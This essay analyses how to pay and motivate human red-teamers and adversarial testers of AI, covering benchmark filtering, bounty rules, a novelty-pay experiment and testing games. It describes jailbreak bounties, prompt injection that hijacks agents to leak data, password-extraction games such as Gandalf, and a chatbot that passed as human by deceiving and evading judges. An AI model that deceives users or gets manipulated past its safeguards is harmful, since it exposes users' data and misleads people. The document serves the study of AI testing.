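Organisers have increasingly turned to specialists to question recent models. *Humanity's Last Exam* kept a question only if leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices.

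When Humanity's Last Exam was released in January 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, its o1 8.0% and its o3-mini, tested only on the text-only questions, 13.4%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly by design, because they filtered out questions that existing models could answer. The scores were above zero mainly because a model may miss a question on one try and get it right on the next. For the same reason, they warn against reading much into small differences between scores near zero.

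They also asked each model to rate its confidence, and found that it was often confident and wrong. The filter probably exaggerates this. If a model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, its confidence is accurate on the full set of questions. But if an organiser keeps only the questions it missed, the model will still report 80% confidence in answers that are all wrong.

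The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and that the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the correct answer appears to have failed. About one in five of the remaining questions is now faulty, up from one in 20. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions would be faulty. Reviewers then have to find the faulty questions, which make up a larger share of what remains when the models in the filter are stronger.

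The reviewers seem to have missed many wrong answers. Phan and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, which concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. If the estimate is right, a model that answered every chemistry and biology question correctly would get only about 70% of the marks in those subjects.

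Scores have risen since the release. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *ReThinker* (2026), a February paper on scientific reasoning, gives scores of about 25.4% for Grok-4, a 2025 model from xAI, and over 90% for human experts. The human score is hard to reconcile with the FutureHouse audit, at least in chemistry and biology, since experts marked against a faulty key would lose points for correct answers. By December 2026, the best models are considerably stronger than Grok-4. As models answer more of the sound questions, faulty ones make up a growing share of those they still miss. A developer who wants to know what a leading model is bad at will first have to recheck the answer key for the questions it missed.

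## What should testers be paid for?

The bonus for fooling BERT seems to have unintentionally steered testers away from questions about dates. A payment rule also determines who loses out when an hour of trying produces nothing.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers. The incentives ranged from fixed fees and prize money to appeals to help make AI safe, and the time allowed from thirty minutes to two weeks. Few experiments compare payment rules, so the case for most rules rests on reasoning and arithmetic.

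### Five ways to spend $300

Suppose an organiser has $300 to pay 20 equally skilled testers, who make 30 attempts each. If 2% of the 600 attempts produce a validated failure, the organiser can expect 12 failures. Suppose these 12 come from only four different weaknesses.

| Rule | Payment | Testers who earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $15 each | none |
| Bonus per validated failure | $25 per failure | about 11 |
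| First finder only | $75 for the first report of each weakness | at least 16 |
| Rank-based prizes | $150, $100 and $50 for the top three | 17 |
| Payment for novelty | more for unfamiliar failures, less for familiar ones | about 11 |

(The chance of finding nothing in 30 attempts is 0.98^30, or 55%, which is 11 testers in 20.)

With a flat fee, the organiser bears all the risk, paying $300 even if nobody finds anything. Testers can spend ten attempts on an idea that will probably fail without losing money, but they also earn the same $15 for 30 careless attempts. The organiser therefore has to judge effort some other way, for instance by reading a sample of attempts and not inviting careless testers back.

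A bonus for each validated failure gives testers a reason to try, but it leaves them bearing most of the risk. It also encourages them to repeat what works. Suppose the bonus is $25 and a tester discovers a trick that works half the time. Ten more attempts with that trick earn $125 on average, while ten attempts at something new, at the usual 2% success rate, earn $5. The organiser pays as much for the fifth success with a trick as for the first, but learns very little from it.

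A bonus also attracts false claims, which somebody has to check. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that curl, an open-source software project, ended its bounty for security flaws in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, some of them AI-generated. If a program can write a plausible report in a minute, even a 1% chance of a $500 bounty makes the report worth filing. At that rate, if each report takes an hour to check, the project needs 100 hours of checking to find one genuine flaw.

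Paying only the first tester to report a weakness keeps the organiser from paying for it more than once. It also encourages testers to report quickly and to look where others haven't. But testers often can't see what others have already reported, so a late starter may spend hours on a weakness that no longer earns anything. The rule also discourages testers from sharing promising ideas. Repeat reports have some value to a developer, too. If nine of the 20 testers independently find the same weakness, ordinary users will probably find it as well, but testers who expect no payment may not bother to report it.

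Rank-based prizes don't shrink as the system improves. If testers' success rate falls from 2% to a third of 1%, the expected number of failures found in 600 attempts drops from 12 to 2. With a bonus of $25 per failure, the testers would share $50 instead of $300. A $300 prize pool still pays out in full, and a tester who finds a single failure may win the top prize. This may be one attraction of the prize pools offered by Gray Swan, a company that runs contests against AI safeguards. But prizes only motivate people who think they can win. A tester in fifteenth place has little reason to continue, even though their next attempt might find something the leaders missed. *Humanity's Last Exam* reduced this problem by spreading its pool over 550 prizes. If the ranking counts failures, it also rewards repetition as much as a per-failure bonus does.

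Paying for novelty is meant to discourage repetition directly. The first-finder rule does this crudely, paying in full for the first report of a weakness and nothing for later ones. A graded version would pay something for a failure that partly resembles earlier ones, much as *Beat the Machine* graded its bonus by the classifier's confidence. The organiser would then need a way to measure novelty, and testers would have to think about whether a failure is new as well as how to cause one.

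### An experiment on paying for novelty

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments, run in April and July 2025, that tried the graded version. The paper is an unfinished draft, with missing tables and notes about work still to do. Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), gives a fuller analysis.

The researchers used Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, to recruit 521 people for the first experiment and 554 for the second. Each person chatted three times with a small language model that had weak safeguards, trying to make it produce harassing replies. Software scored every reply live on two scales from 0 to 1. A moderation program from OpenAI rated how harassing the reply was. Another program rated the reply's novelty by comparing it in meaning with the most similar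 earlier reply anyone in the same group had obtained. It ignored earlier replies from the current chat, so testers could refine an idea without losing novelty points.

The researchers randomly assigned testers to two groups. The control group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus in proportion to it. The novelty group saw both the harassment and novelty scores and earned a bonus in proportion to their product. Only the highest-earning reply in each chat counted toward the bonus.

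Take a reply that scores 0.6 for harassment and 0.3 for novelty. A tester in the control group would get 0.6 of the full bonus. In the first experiment, a tester in the novelty group would get

0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

That is much less money for the same reply, and it might make people try less hard. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added 1 to the novelty score when they calculated the bonus, which gives

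0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78.

So for the same reply, the novelty group could not earn more than the control group in the first experiment, and could not earn less in the second.

Rehse and colleagues expected novelty pay to raise novelty-weighted harassment, which is harassment times novelty on the original scales. It fell by about a fifth in both experiments. These are Walter's averages, based on the reply with the highest novelty-weighted harassment in each chat:

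| | First: control | First: novelty pay | Second: control | Second: novelty pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Choosing replies this way should favour the novelty group, whose members, unlike the control group, were paid for exactly that product. The novelty group still did worse, because its replies were clearly less harassing and hardly more novel.

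The p-values for the control group's lead in novelty-weighted harassment are 0.025 and 0.037, from tests that look for a difference in that direction only. Because the researchers had predicted the opposite, a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, is fairer. It gives 0.050 and 0.074, so the evidence is borderline. Walter calls both results significant, although the second misses the usual 5% cut-off on the two-sided test. The evidence for the fall in harassment is stronger, with two-sided p-values of 0.005 and 0.016.

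Novelty pay slightly shifted where people searched. Walter compared the average position of each group's messages on a map of meanings. In both experiments, the groups differed by more than chance would explain, but the gap was only about 5% of the typical distance between a message and its own group's average. The shift added almost no variety to the best replies.

The novelty score may have given testers too little guidance. As Walter points out, a tester who sees a score of 0.3 learns that the reply resembles earlier ones but not which topics are still unexplored. Skill also mattered, since testers whose bonuses were above the median produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment in both groups. Novelty pay did not improve even these testers' results.

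Novelty pay looks better among replies that scored at least 0.5 for harassment. Their average novelty was 0.425 in the novelty group and 0.406 in the control group in the first experiment, and 0.419 and 0.403 in the second. Walter concludes that organisers should combine novelty pay with a minimum standard of harm. The idea is sensible, but this comparison doesn't test it, because it leaves out the weak replies, which were more common under novelty pay, and because the testers who still got a harassing reply may have been the more skilled ones. To test the idea, an organiser would have to tell testers about the minimum in advance and pay accordingly.

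Rehse and colleagues also report that novelty pay yielded more novelty-weighted harassment per unit of bonus than the control group's pay in the first experiment, and less in the second. They acknowledge that this partly reflects the design, but the formulas alone would produce nearly the whole pattern even if testers had behaved identically. The reply in the example has a novelty-weighted harassment of 0.18 whichever group it comes from. Dividing this by the bonus paid gives 0.30 for the control group, 1.00 for novelty pay in the first experiment and 0.23 for novelty pay in the second.

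### Did the novelty group just try less hard?

In their draft, Rehse and colleagues argue that effort cannot explain any difference in the second experiment, because the novelty group earned at least as much for the same reply. Later in the draft, they concede that they cannot perfectly control for effort.

The second experiment makes low pay an unlikely explanation. The novelty group earned between one and two times as much as the control group for each gain in harassment, but still produced less of it. People may also try less because a task is confusing or discouraging. A tester who finally gets a harassing reply may lose heart on seeing a low novelty score beside it, whatever the rate of pay. The researchers also did not tell participants about the other group's bonuses, so the novelty group could not know it was paid better.

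The number of messages per chat is a rough measure of effort. In the second experiment, it hardly differed between the control group (9.72) and the novelty group (9.54, p = 0.63). The draft also reports no significant difference in the first experiment, but Walter's later figures are 9.29 for the control group and 8.47 for the novelty group (p = 0.023). That p-value is probably too low, because the test treats the 1,563 chats as independent although they came from 521 people. Novelty pay may therefore have slightly reduced activity when it paid less, and it had no clear effect when it paid more.

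Walter also used a language model to count the different tactics in each chat, treating the use of several as a sign of effort. The control group averaged slightly more tactics than the novelty group in both experiments (3.15 versus 2.81 in the first, and 3.23 versus 2.99 in the second). The novelty group may have tried less hard, or it may have spent more time on each idea. These counts don't show how much thought went into each message, and Walter accepts that the study could not measure mental effort directly.

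The second experiment changed the level of pay and also gave testers much less reason to pursue novelty. Raising novelty from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the bonus by a third under the first formula, but by less than 8% under the second, because the multiplier only rises from 1.3 to 1.4. Harassment still fell by 22%, compared with 28% in the first experiment. Perhaps seeing a second score distracted testers, regardless of how it affected their pay. A third group that saw the novelty score but earned money only for harassment would help to separate the effect of the display from the effect of the pay.

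### Ending the task early

An organiser can also reward success by letting testers finish sooner. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, a worker finished with a picture after fooling the model once or asking ten questions. If the fee per picture is fixed, a tester who fools the model quickly earns more per hour, so the organiser needs no separate bonus for success. The ten-question limit also caps the time a tester can spend on a picture without success. On average, a validated model failure took about five tries and just under four minutes, or 43 seconds a try. At that pace, ten unsuccessful tries would take about seven minutes.

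The rule also encourages some variety, because each success moves the tester on to a new picture. But the tester can try the same trick on the next picture, and has no reason to look for a second, deeper failure in a picture after finding an easy one.

Like a bonus, the reward fades as the system improves. If each question has a chance p of fooling the model, the expected number of questions per picture is

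(1 − (1 − p)^10) ÷ p.

If testers can stop at their first success or after ten questions, a tester who tries hard and succeeds 20% of the time writes about 4.5 questions on average. That is less than half the work of a tester who types ten questions at random and never succeeds. At a 1% success rate, the careful tester writes about 9.6 questions, which saves less than half a question. If a careful question takes even 10% longer to write than a careless one, the careless tester then finishes first on average.

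A stopping rule also requires validating the failures testers claim, since they can finish early by claiming one that didn't happen. In this project, validators confirmed 28,522 of 33,074 claimed failures, leaving about one in seven unconfirmed, though many of those may have been honest mistakes.

### OpenAI's bounties in 2026

OpenAI runs several bounties with very different terms. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for finding ways to abuse its products. For example, it covers attacks in which planted text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly.

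The public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It also excludes other breaches of content policy unless the tester can show an effect on safety or abuse. Someone who gets ChatGPT to be rude, or to give information that is easy to find with a search engine, earns nothing. OpenAI may make exceptions case by case for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

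These exclusions save OpenAI from paying for thousands of insults, but most of the testing that Anthropic's crowd workers did would earn nothing under them. The 50% rule also rules out payment for rare failures, such as an attack that works one time in ten, even though a criminal who tried that attack on 10,000 users would succeed about 1,000 times. A tester also has to repeat an attack many times to show that it meets the threshold, and isn't paid for that work if the attack succeeds only 40% of the time.

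OpenAI has private programmes for jailbreaks that concern biological weapons and similar dangers. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June, offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a universal jailbreak. This meant one prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without setting off its moderation. OpenAI invited a vetted list of specialists and reviewed applications from others. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

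In July, OpenAI (2026) made this a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience. Those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The July announcement does not say that only the first finder will get the $50,000.

That detail matters a good deal to a tester. Suppose OpenAI admits N testers who each have a chance q of succeeding, and all who succeed are equally likely to be first. If only the first gets paid, each tester's expected reward is

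award × (1 − (1 − q)^N) ÷ N.

If 50 testers each have a 2% chance of succeeding and only one can win a $25,000 award, each tester's expected reward is about $318. If the work takes 40 hours, that is $8 an hour, and on average nearly 99% of the testers get nothing. Doubling the award to $50,000 raises the expected reward to $636, or $16 an hour. If everyone who succeeds gets $50,000, it rises to $1,000, or $25 an hour.

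Restricting entry raises the expected reward for those who get in. With 200 testers instead of 50, the expected reward under the $25,000 first-finder rule would be only $123. But people OpenAI turns away have no chance of an award, and applicants have to spend time applying before they know whether they can compete.

OpenAI used to state more clearly what partial success would earn. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions and offered, besides the $25,000, a fixed $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten with several different prompts. The 2026 programmes offer smaller awards for "partial wins" at OpenAI's discretion. A tester whose prompt works on four of the five questions doesn't know whether that will earn $10,000 or nothing, and a cautious tester will expect little. But five questions may be easier to clear than ten. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance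 on each question, it would clear all five 33% of the time and all ten only 11% of the time.

Secrecy reduces the non-cash part of the reward. A tester who can publish a find may gain a reputation, a paper or a job offer, and even a failed attempt can make an informative article. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, testers who find nothing in 40 hours can't publish an account of what they tried. OpenAI has a good reason for secrecy, since a published jailbreak might help somebody make a biological weapon. But testers who give up the chance to publish would reasonably want more cash, or at least a fee for their time.

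OpenAI's security bounty, for conventional software flaws, is more generous and more predictable. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised the midpoints of its reward ranges more than fourfold on average in November. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, bonuses multiply the base reward by 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, and researchers with a long record get a loyalty bonus. In the largest example, $100,000 becomes $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15.

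The 1.30 multiplier is a simpler way to pay for novelty than the score Rehse and colleagues used. Testers know in advance where to look and don't have to guess how their find will compare with everyone else's. Walter cites field evidence from bug bounties that higher rewards redirect effort towards more valuable targets. But the organiser has to choose the area, so the multiplier won't lead testers to a problem that nobody at the company has thought of. The quality bonus rewards reports that reliably reproduce the flaw, which take testers longer to write but save the validators time.

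In all of these programmes, OpenAI writes the rules, judges the finds and pays for them. A company that does all three can save money by rejecting a borderline claim, and a tester bound to secrecy can't easily appeal to outside opinion. Rehse, Valet and Walter's *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* had earlier proposed organising the work as a market. Their institute, ZEW, says the plan would give organisers, testers and validators separate roles and incentives. Developers would pay for the testing but independent bodies would carry it out, much as outside firms audit a company's accounts. Walter argued in ZEW's German announcement that developers would then have a reason to test their models well beforehand, since the process costs less when testers find less misbehaviour. But if the saving comes out of testers' bonuses, the best-prepared developers will offer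 testers the least. A base fee for attempts that find nothing would keep testers working on those models, but it would weaken the developer's incentive to test beforehand.

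## Can a game keep testers trying?

Base fees get expensive when failures are rare. But many people play computer games for hours without pay, even when they keep losing, so several research groups have turned the search for failures into a game.

They built on "games with a purpose", in which players do useful work as a by-product of playing. In the best known, the ESP Game of 2003, two strangers saw the same picture, and each tried to type a word that the other would type. The easiest way to match was to name something in it, so each match gave the organisers a label for the picture. By July 2008, 200,000 players had supplied more than 50 million labels. They earned points, levels and places on high-score lists instead of wages.

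The game's designers judged such games by a simple product:

expected contribution = output per hour × total hours an average player spends on the game

The ESP Game produced about 233 labels per hour of play, and the average player spent 91 minutes on it, so each new player could be expected to contribute about 353 labels. A testing game produces validated failures, which get rarer as the system improves. Players then have to stay longer to contribute as much, even though they win less often.

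Chu, Gillani and Makini (2020), in *Games for Fairness and Interpretability*, proposed a scoring rule that might help. In their game, "Break the Bot", two players see an input and the model's output, for instance a street scene in which the model detects a stop sign with 85% confidence. Each player makes a small change to the scene, and whoever shifts the output most with the smallest change gets more points. A player who cuts the model's confidence to 60% can win the round even though the model still recognises the sign. Players could therefore keep scoring against a model that rarely fails, but the organiser would collect many near misses. Chu and colleagues did not test the game.

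### Points for a failed attempt

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which paid Mechanical Turk workers wrote yes/no questions or statements about everyday matters. Each time, the game suggested a topic and a linking phrase. Given "playing card" and "is capable of", one player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". The language model RoBERTa answered each entry at once, and the player marked its answer right or wrong.

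Players also spent part of their time validating other people's questions. The scoring was as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The AI answers wrongly | +5 |
| The AI answers wrongly and the question uses the suggested topic | 4 more |
| The AI answers wrongly and the question uses the suggested phrase | 4 more |
| The AI answers correctly | +3 |
| The player validates someone else's question | +2 |
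| The player gets a validation question with a known answer wrong | −1 |
| The final answer, after validation, differs from the player's | −2 |
| The quality check discards the question as bad | −3 |

Workers received $4.40 for every 300 points, or about 1.5 cents a point.

Talmor and colleagues gave the 3 points for a failed attempt "for the effort invested". These points matter more as the AI improves. If a player always uses both suggestions and beats the AI with probability s, the expected score per question, before deductions, is

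13s + 3(1 − s) = 3 + 10s.

When a player's success rate drops from 35% to 1%, the points they earn fall by about half, from 6.5 to 3.1. Without the points for failed attempts, they would fall by 97%.

But a careful question that beats the AI 1% of the time earns 3.1 points on average, and a careless one that never beats it earns 3. If the careful question takes even 4% longer to write, the careless player earns more per minute. The points keep people playing without giving them much reason to think hard. The deduction for bad questions helps a little, since it cancels the 3 points when a nonsensical question fails.

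The 2-point deduction was meant to stop players from falsely claiming that the AI was wrong, but on the stated numbers it looks too small. A false claim could earn 13 points and lose 2, leaving 11, while an honest report would earn 3. The deduction would deter cheating only if the organisers also took back the 13 points. As another safeguard, they excluded from the dataset all the work of anyone who validated badly or had 30% or more of their questions discarded.

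The game did not replace much of the pay. In an average session of 18 minutes, a worker wrote 32.3 questions, beat the AI with 12.2 of them and validated 26.2 others. A worker who did this and used both suggestions every time would earn about 271 points before deductions, or $3.98, which is about $13 an hour.

Talmor and colleagues put the total cost at $0.17 per question, compared with $0.33 for the first CommonsenseQA, which was not made with a game. Players in an average session earned points worth about 12 cents per question written, so the $0.17 probably covers every question written. If it does, each question that the researchers kept cost about $1.70, because only 14,343 of the 144,682 questions went into the dataset.

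### Showing players how they are doing

Partway through, the researchers began showing each player a bar chart of how often they beat the AI, the share of their questions that passed the quality check, and their accuracy as a validator. The bars were red below 15%, yellow below 30% and green above that. Players beat the AI with an average of 26.8% of their questions in the ten days before the chart appeared and 35% in the ten days after.

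The chart may well have helped, particularly since the average player had been just short of green and had a target within reach. But this is a before-and-after comparison, with no randomly chosen group that kept playing without the chart. Players also had more practice by the second period, and some of the weaker ones may have left. The chart showed the quality check separately, so the 35% probably includes questions that validators later rejected. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more effort, because players may have found an easy trick and repeated it.

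The researchers introduced the 3-point deduction together with daily notices about bad questions, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The notices showed players which of their questions the quality check had discarded and where validators had changed the answer. After both changes, validators agreed with players' answers 4.8 percentage points more often. But the questions also became easier for AI. UNICORN, a much larger model than the one in the game, answered almost 70% of them correctly, up from 66%.

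Talmor and colleagues think players became wary of questions that might be too hard for the validators. This would have been sensible, because players risked losing points on a hard but fair question if the validators didn't know the answer. Part of UNICORN's gain may have come from fewer questions having a wrong answer on record, which would raise a model's score even if the questions were just as hard.

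The researchers also retrained the AI in the game five times on the questions collected so far. Over this period, their best models' accuracy on newly written questions fell from 74% to 66%. Retraining stops a repeated trick from working, so players have to think of another. This was another before-and-after comparison, so practice alone might have made the questions harder. The twenty-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues is better evidence because it had comparison groups, and sentences grew more complex only in the group whose model kept changing.

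### Who did the work?

The game had 2,537 players, about 30 times the number of people who worked on the first CommonsenseQA. Talmor and colleagues take this as a sign of the game's appeal. They kept questions from 351 players. Of these, 55 wrote more than 85% of the dataset, averaging at least 220 questions each, while the other 296 averaged about seven.

When contributions are this uneven, an organiser gains more from recruiting well than from motivating everyone a little more. Getting the 296 to write 50% more would have added less than 8% to the dataset. Six more people like the top 55 would have added about 9%, and the game would have needed fewer than 300 new players to find them at its existing rate. The game was partly a way to find such people, and the researchers say its appeal let them choose those who were good at beating the AI.

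These figures don't show why the 55 kept going. They may have enjoyed the game more than others, but good players also earned more. Someone who beat the AI half the time averaged 8 points a question, twice as much as someone who beat it a tenth of the time. Players' comments after sessions were mostly positive, and "fun" was a common theme, but people who disliked the game had probably quit early.

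### When the machine keeps winning

Players of WinoGAViL, a game about pictures, said more about what it is like to lose. Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues (2022) based the game on the board game Codenames. A player sees between 5 and 12 pictures, picks a few and writes a one-word cue that connects them. "Werewolf", for example, might connect a puppy and a full moon. An AI model and three other people then guess which pictures the player meant.

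The model's score is the number of pictures that both it and the player chose, divided by the number that either chose. One player chose three pictures for the cue "pogonophile" (a lover of beards). The model found one of the three and added two wrong ones, so it scored 1 ÷ 5 = 20%, and the player's fooling score was the remaining 80%. The bonus rewarded partial success, with 3 cents for a fooling score of 50%, 7 cents from 60%, 18 cents from 67% and 27 cents from 80%. To discourage cues that would baffle anybody, players got the bonus only if the human guessers averaged at least 80%.

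The 18 people who wrote cues had all passed a test of their ability to fool the model, and workers on the project earned $14 an hour on average. Even so, one said writing cues made them feel "kind of" stupid, though solving other people's was "a blast". Another found it discouraging that the AI seemed to guess nearly everything. Others said seeing its guesses helped them find its weak points or made them think harder. Bitton and colleagues published only a few comments on each question, which they considered representative, so we can't tell how common each reaction was.

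Players also disagreed about the bonus. One said it kept them going when they ran out of ideas, and another found it too small to matter. A third admitted to sometimes replacing a good cue with a "performance cue", a word such as "human" or "male" that the model nearly always got wrong and people easily got right. Such a cue passes the human check and earns the full bonus, but the researchers see the same weakness again.

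Both games used small models that newer ones have long surpassed, so even the discouraged players faced an opponent that is weak by present standards. Players of CommonsenseQA 2.0 won about one attempt in three. The results therefore show how people respond to points and bonuses when they win fairly often, but not how long the same people would play against a leading model of 2026 that they might beat once in a hundred tries.

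### Planted errors and promised tokens

One way to keep players winning is to plant errors for them to find. *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* (Yadav, Tomar and colleagues, 2024) describes GAP, a game on the messaging app Telegram that does this. Players question an AI about ten pictures, with up to two minutes for each, and try to get a wrong answer. Five of the pictures are simple ones that the model describes reliably, but players don't know which five. On these, the game sometimes secretly instructs the model to give a subtly wrong answer, and a player who catches it earns 20 points. The other five pictures are more complex, and real failures on them earn nothing because the game can't check them immediately.

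The organisers choose how often to plant errors, so players can keep scoring no matter how good the model becomes. But players earn points for spotting wrong answers, which is easiest after asking an easy question, so those who understand the scoring have no reason to ask hard questions. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that players might learn to tell the two kinds of picture apart and stop trying on the complex ones, though their manual checks found no sign of this.

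Planted errors also serve as a check on the players. The researchers accept a claimed failure on a complex picture if "wrong" verdicts on the simple pictures are right more than 80% of the time. This assumes that the verdicts are equally reliable on both kinds of picture, which becomes less plausible as the model improves. Suppose that half of the answers on simple pictures are planted errors, and that players catch 90% of wrong answers but also reject 10% of correct ones. Their "wrong" verdicts on simple pictures are then right

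0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% of the time.

If the model errs on only 5% of questions about complex pictures, the same players' verdicts there are right

0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095) = 32% of the time.

The claims would pass the test, but two-thirds of them would be mistaken.

GAP attracted more than 50,000 players within weeks. It had a weekly leaderboard, with $150 cash prizes for the top three players and for three drawn at random from the top ten, and it promised cryptocurrency tokens later. The random draw gives the player in tenth place a reason to continue, which prizes for the top three alone would not. But Yadav and colleagues recruited cryptocurrency enthusiasts, on a platform where games that pay in tokens had drawn hundreds of millions of players. They report that such players at first preferred cash and tokens. Many of the 50,000 may have come for the tokens, and those players would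 probably leave if the tokens turned out to be worth little.

### Do players come back?

A game that attracts many players may not keep them. *A Game Interface to Study Semantic Grounding in Text-Based Models* (Mickus, Constant and Paperno, 2021) describes an unpaid online game, in five languages, that asked players which of two words fitted the blanks in a set of sentences. Players could also propose pairs of words that they expected others to confuse, and the researchers planned to test language models on the hardest pairs. The game collected about 7,000 answers in its first month of wide advertising, but users tended to visit only once.

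The researchers had tried several ways to keep people interested. They gave new word pairs priority, so that whoever proposed a pair would soon learn whether it had fooled anyone. They also added contests between friends and results to share on social media, but players made little use of either. A contest only works if both friends are still playing, which is unlikely if most people visit once. Mickus and colleagues suspected that some of their own starting pairs were too hard, and considered letting players opt out of them. They also planned a leaderboard, hoping that players would return to defend their places.

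A leaderboard can get more work out of people while they are playing. *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements* (Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2017) reports a controlled online experiment in which an image-tagging task had points, levels, a leaderboard or none of these. All three increased the number of tags, especially levels and the leaderboard, but none significantly increased intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake. The researchers concluded that the elements worked like outside rewards and increased only the quantity of work. *Measuring the Effect of “Bottom-Up” Gamification* cites a more favourable study by Feyisetan and colleagues, in which game elements made image labelling cheaper and more accurate. Both studies used a task at which people nearly always succeed, so the results may not apply to testers, who may have to fail many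 times in a row.

Levels offer a way round this, because a newcomer can win the easy ones. The largest example is Gandalf, a public game run by the security company Lakera, which Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gandalf the Red*. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and each level adds stronger defences. Since May 2023, more than a million people have played, sending over 40 million prompts and guesses. Their combined playing time is a little over 25 years, or about 13 minutes per player.

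In a trial of a modified version in late 2024, 15,448 users sent about 18 prompts each over five weeks. They solved between one and two levels on average, depending on the model and the chatbot's task. Of those who reached the last level, between 2.9% and 6.4% beat it. The trial identified players by session ID, so it may have counted someone who came back later as a new player, and its figures can't be used to calculate a return rate.

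Players already interested in security seem to get further. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with 11 tasks, for which 504 people registered and 217 played. Almost all active players completed the first task, and 34.1% completed the last. The difference from Gandalf may be due to who played, how hard the tasks were or how the contest was run. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024), a collection of testing games with a leaderboard, reported thousands of users at its launch, which again measures recruitment.

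To measure retention, an organiser could take everyone who first played in a given week and count how many played again in each later week. Some will still be playing when the study ends, and treating them as if they had left that day would understate how long people stay. Game companies avoid this with survival models, which allow for players who have not yet left. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that retention still does not directly measure enjoyment. A player may, for example, return to GAP every week only for the tokens.

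Short visits are a serious problem for an organiser testing a strong model. Testers in the reading-comprehension project by Bartolo and colleagues took 81 minutes on average to produce a validated failure. At that rate, about 85% of players who stayed for 13 minutes would leave without finding one. The organiser could put older, weaker models in the first levels so that newcomers win something, but most players would then leave before they reached the strong model.

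## Why might being questioned back make a tester work harder, or less?

A player who questions a strong model for 13 minutes will probably get only correct answers. If the model also asked the player questions, the player could still win some rounds by answering well. The system asks questions in games such as GameArena and "Human or Not?", but the reasons to expect this to change people's effort come mostly from theory and other kinds of contest.

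In a two-way design, the system can set tasks for the human. After answering a question about Marta's watch, for instance, it might ask one about time zones, and each side would score for right answers. The two sides can also judge each other, for example by guessing whether the other is a person or a machine. Or people can alternate between attack and defence. In a password game like Gandalf, a player might first try to get the chatbot's password and then guard one while the chatbot asks the questions.

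An organiser who wants to know where the system fails learns little from the tester's own mistakes. Having the system question testers is therefore worth the time only if it makes them stay longer or ask better questions, or if the system's questions contain errors.

### The Meta-Turing Test

In Alan Turing's imitation game, people hold typed conversations with humans and machines and try to tell which is which. In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2022) proposes a version in which all the participants, human and machine, judge one another.

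Walsh proposed the Meta-Turing Test mainly because Turing's game rewards deception. In 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced a third of its judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, largely by dodging their questions. Evasion isn't enough in the Meta-Turing Test, because the machine also has to work out whether it is talking to a human or a machine. Walsh adds that Turing's game is based on the assumption that it takes intelligence to recognize intelligence, in which case a machine's ability to judge is also evidence of its intelligence.

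To pass, a machine must consistently convince the humans that it is human and reliably identify the machines that humans can identify. It doesn't have to catch machines that fool people, because if it did, replacing a weak program in the group with a better one could make an unchanged program fail.

Letting only the machines judge would not work either. A program could recite puzzles about ambiguous wording and classify anyone who got them wrong as a machine. In one such puzzle, a trophy won't go into a suitcase because "it's too big", and the participant has to say which of the two is too big. People answered 92% of such questions correctly in an online experiment, while the best program in a 2016 contest got 58%. Language models have since learned to answer them, so this trick no longer works. In the Meta-Turing Test, humans would notice a participant who only recited puzzles.

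Walsh wanted a test that was harder to cheat, and does not claim that people would try harder in it. They might, since they could now be mistaken for machines themselves. But the test detects whether a machine passes for human, not whether it makes mistakes, and a judge may spot a machine because it knows too much. Walsh's variant of the trophy test is more useful for an organiser looking for wrong answers. In it, participants write trophy-style questions for each other to answer, so a machine can fail by answering badly or by setting a bad question.

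### What could make testers try harder?

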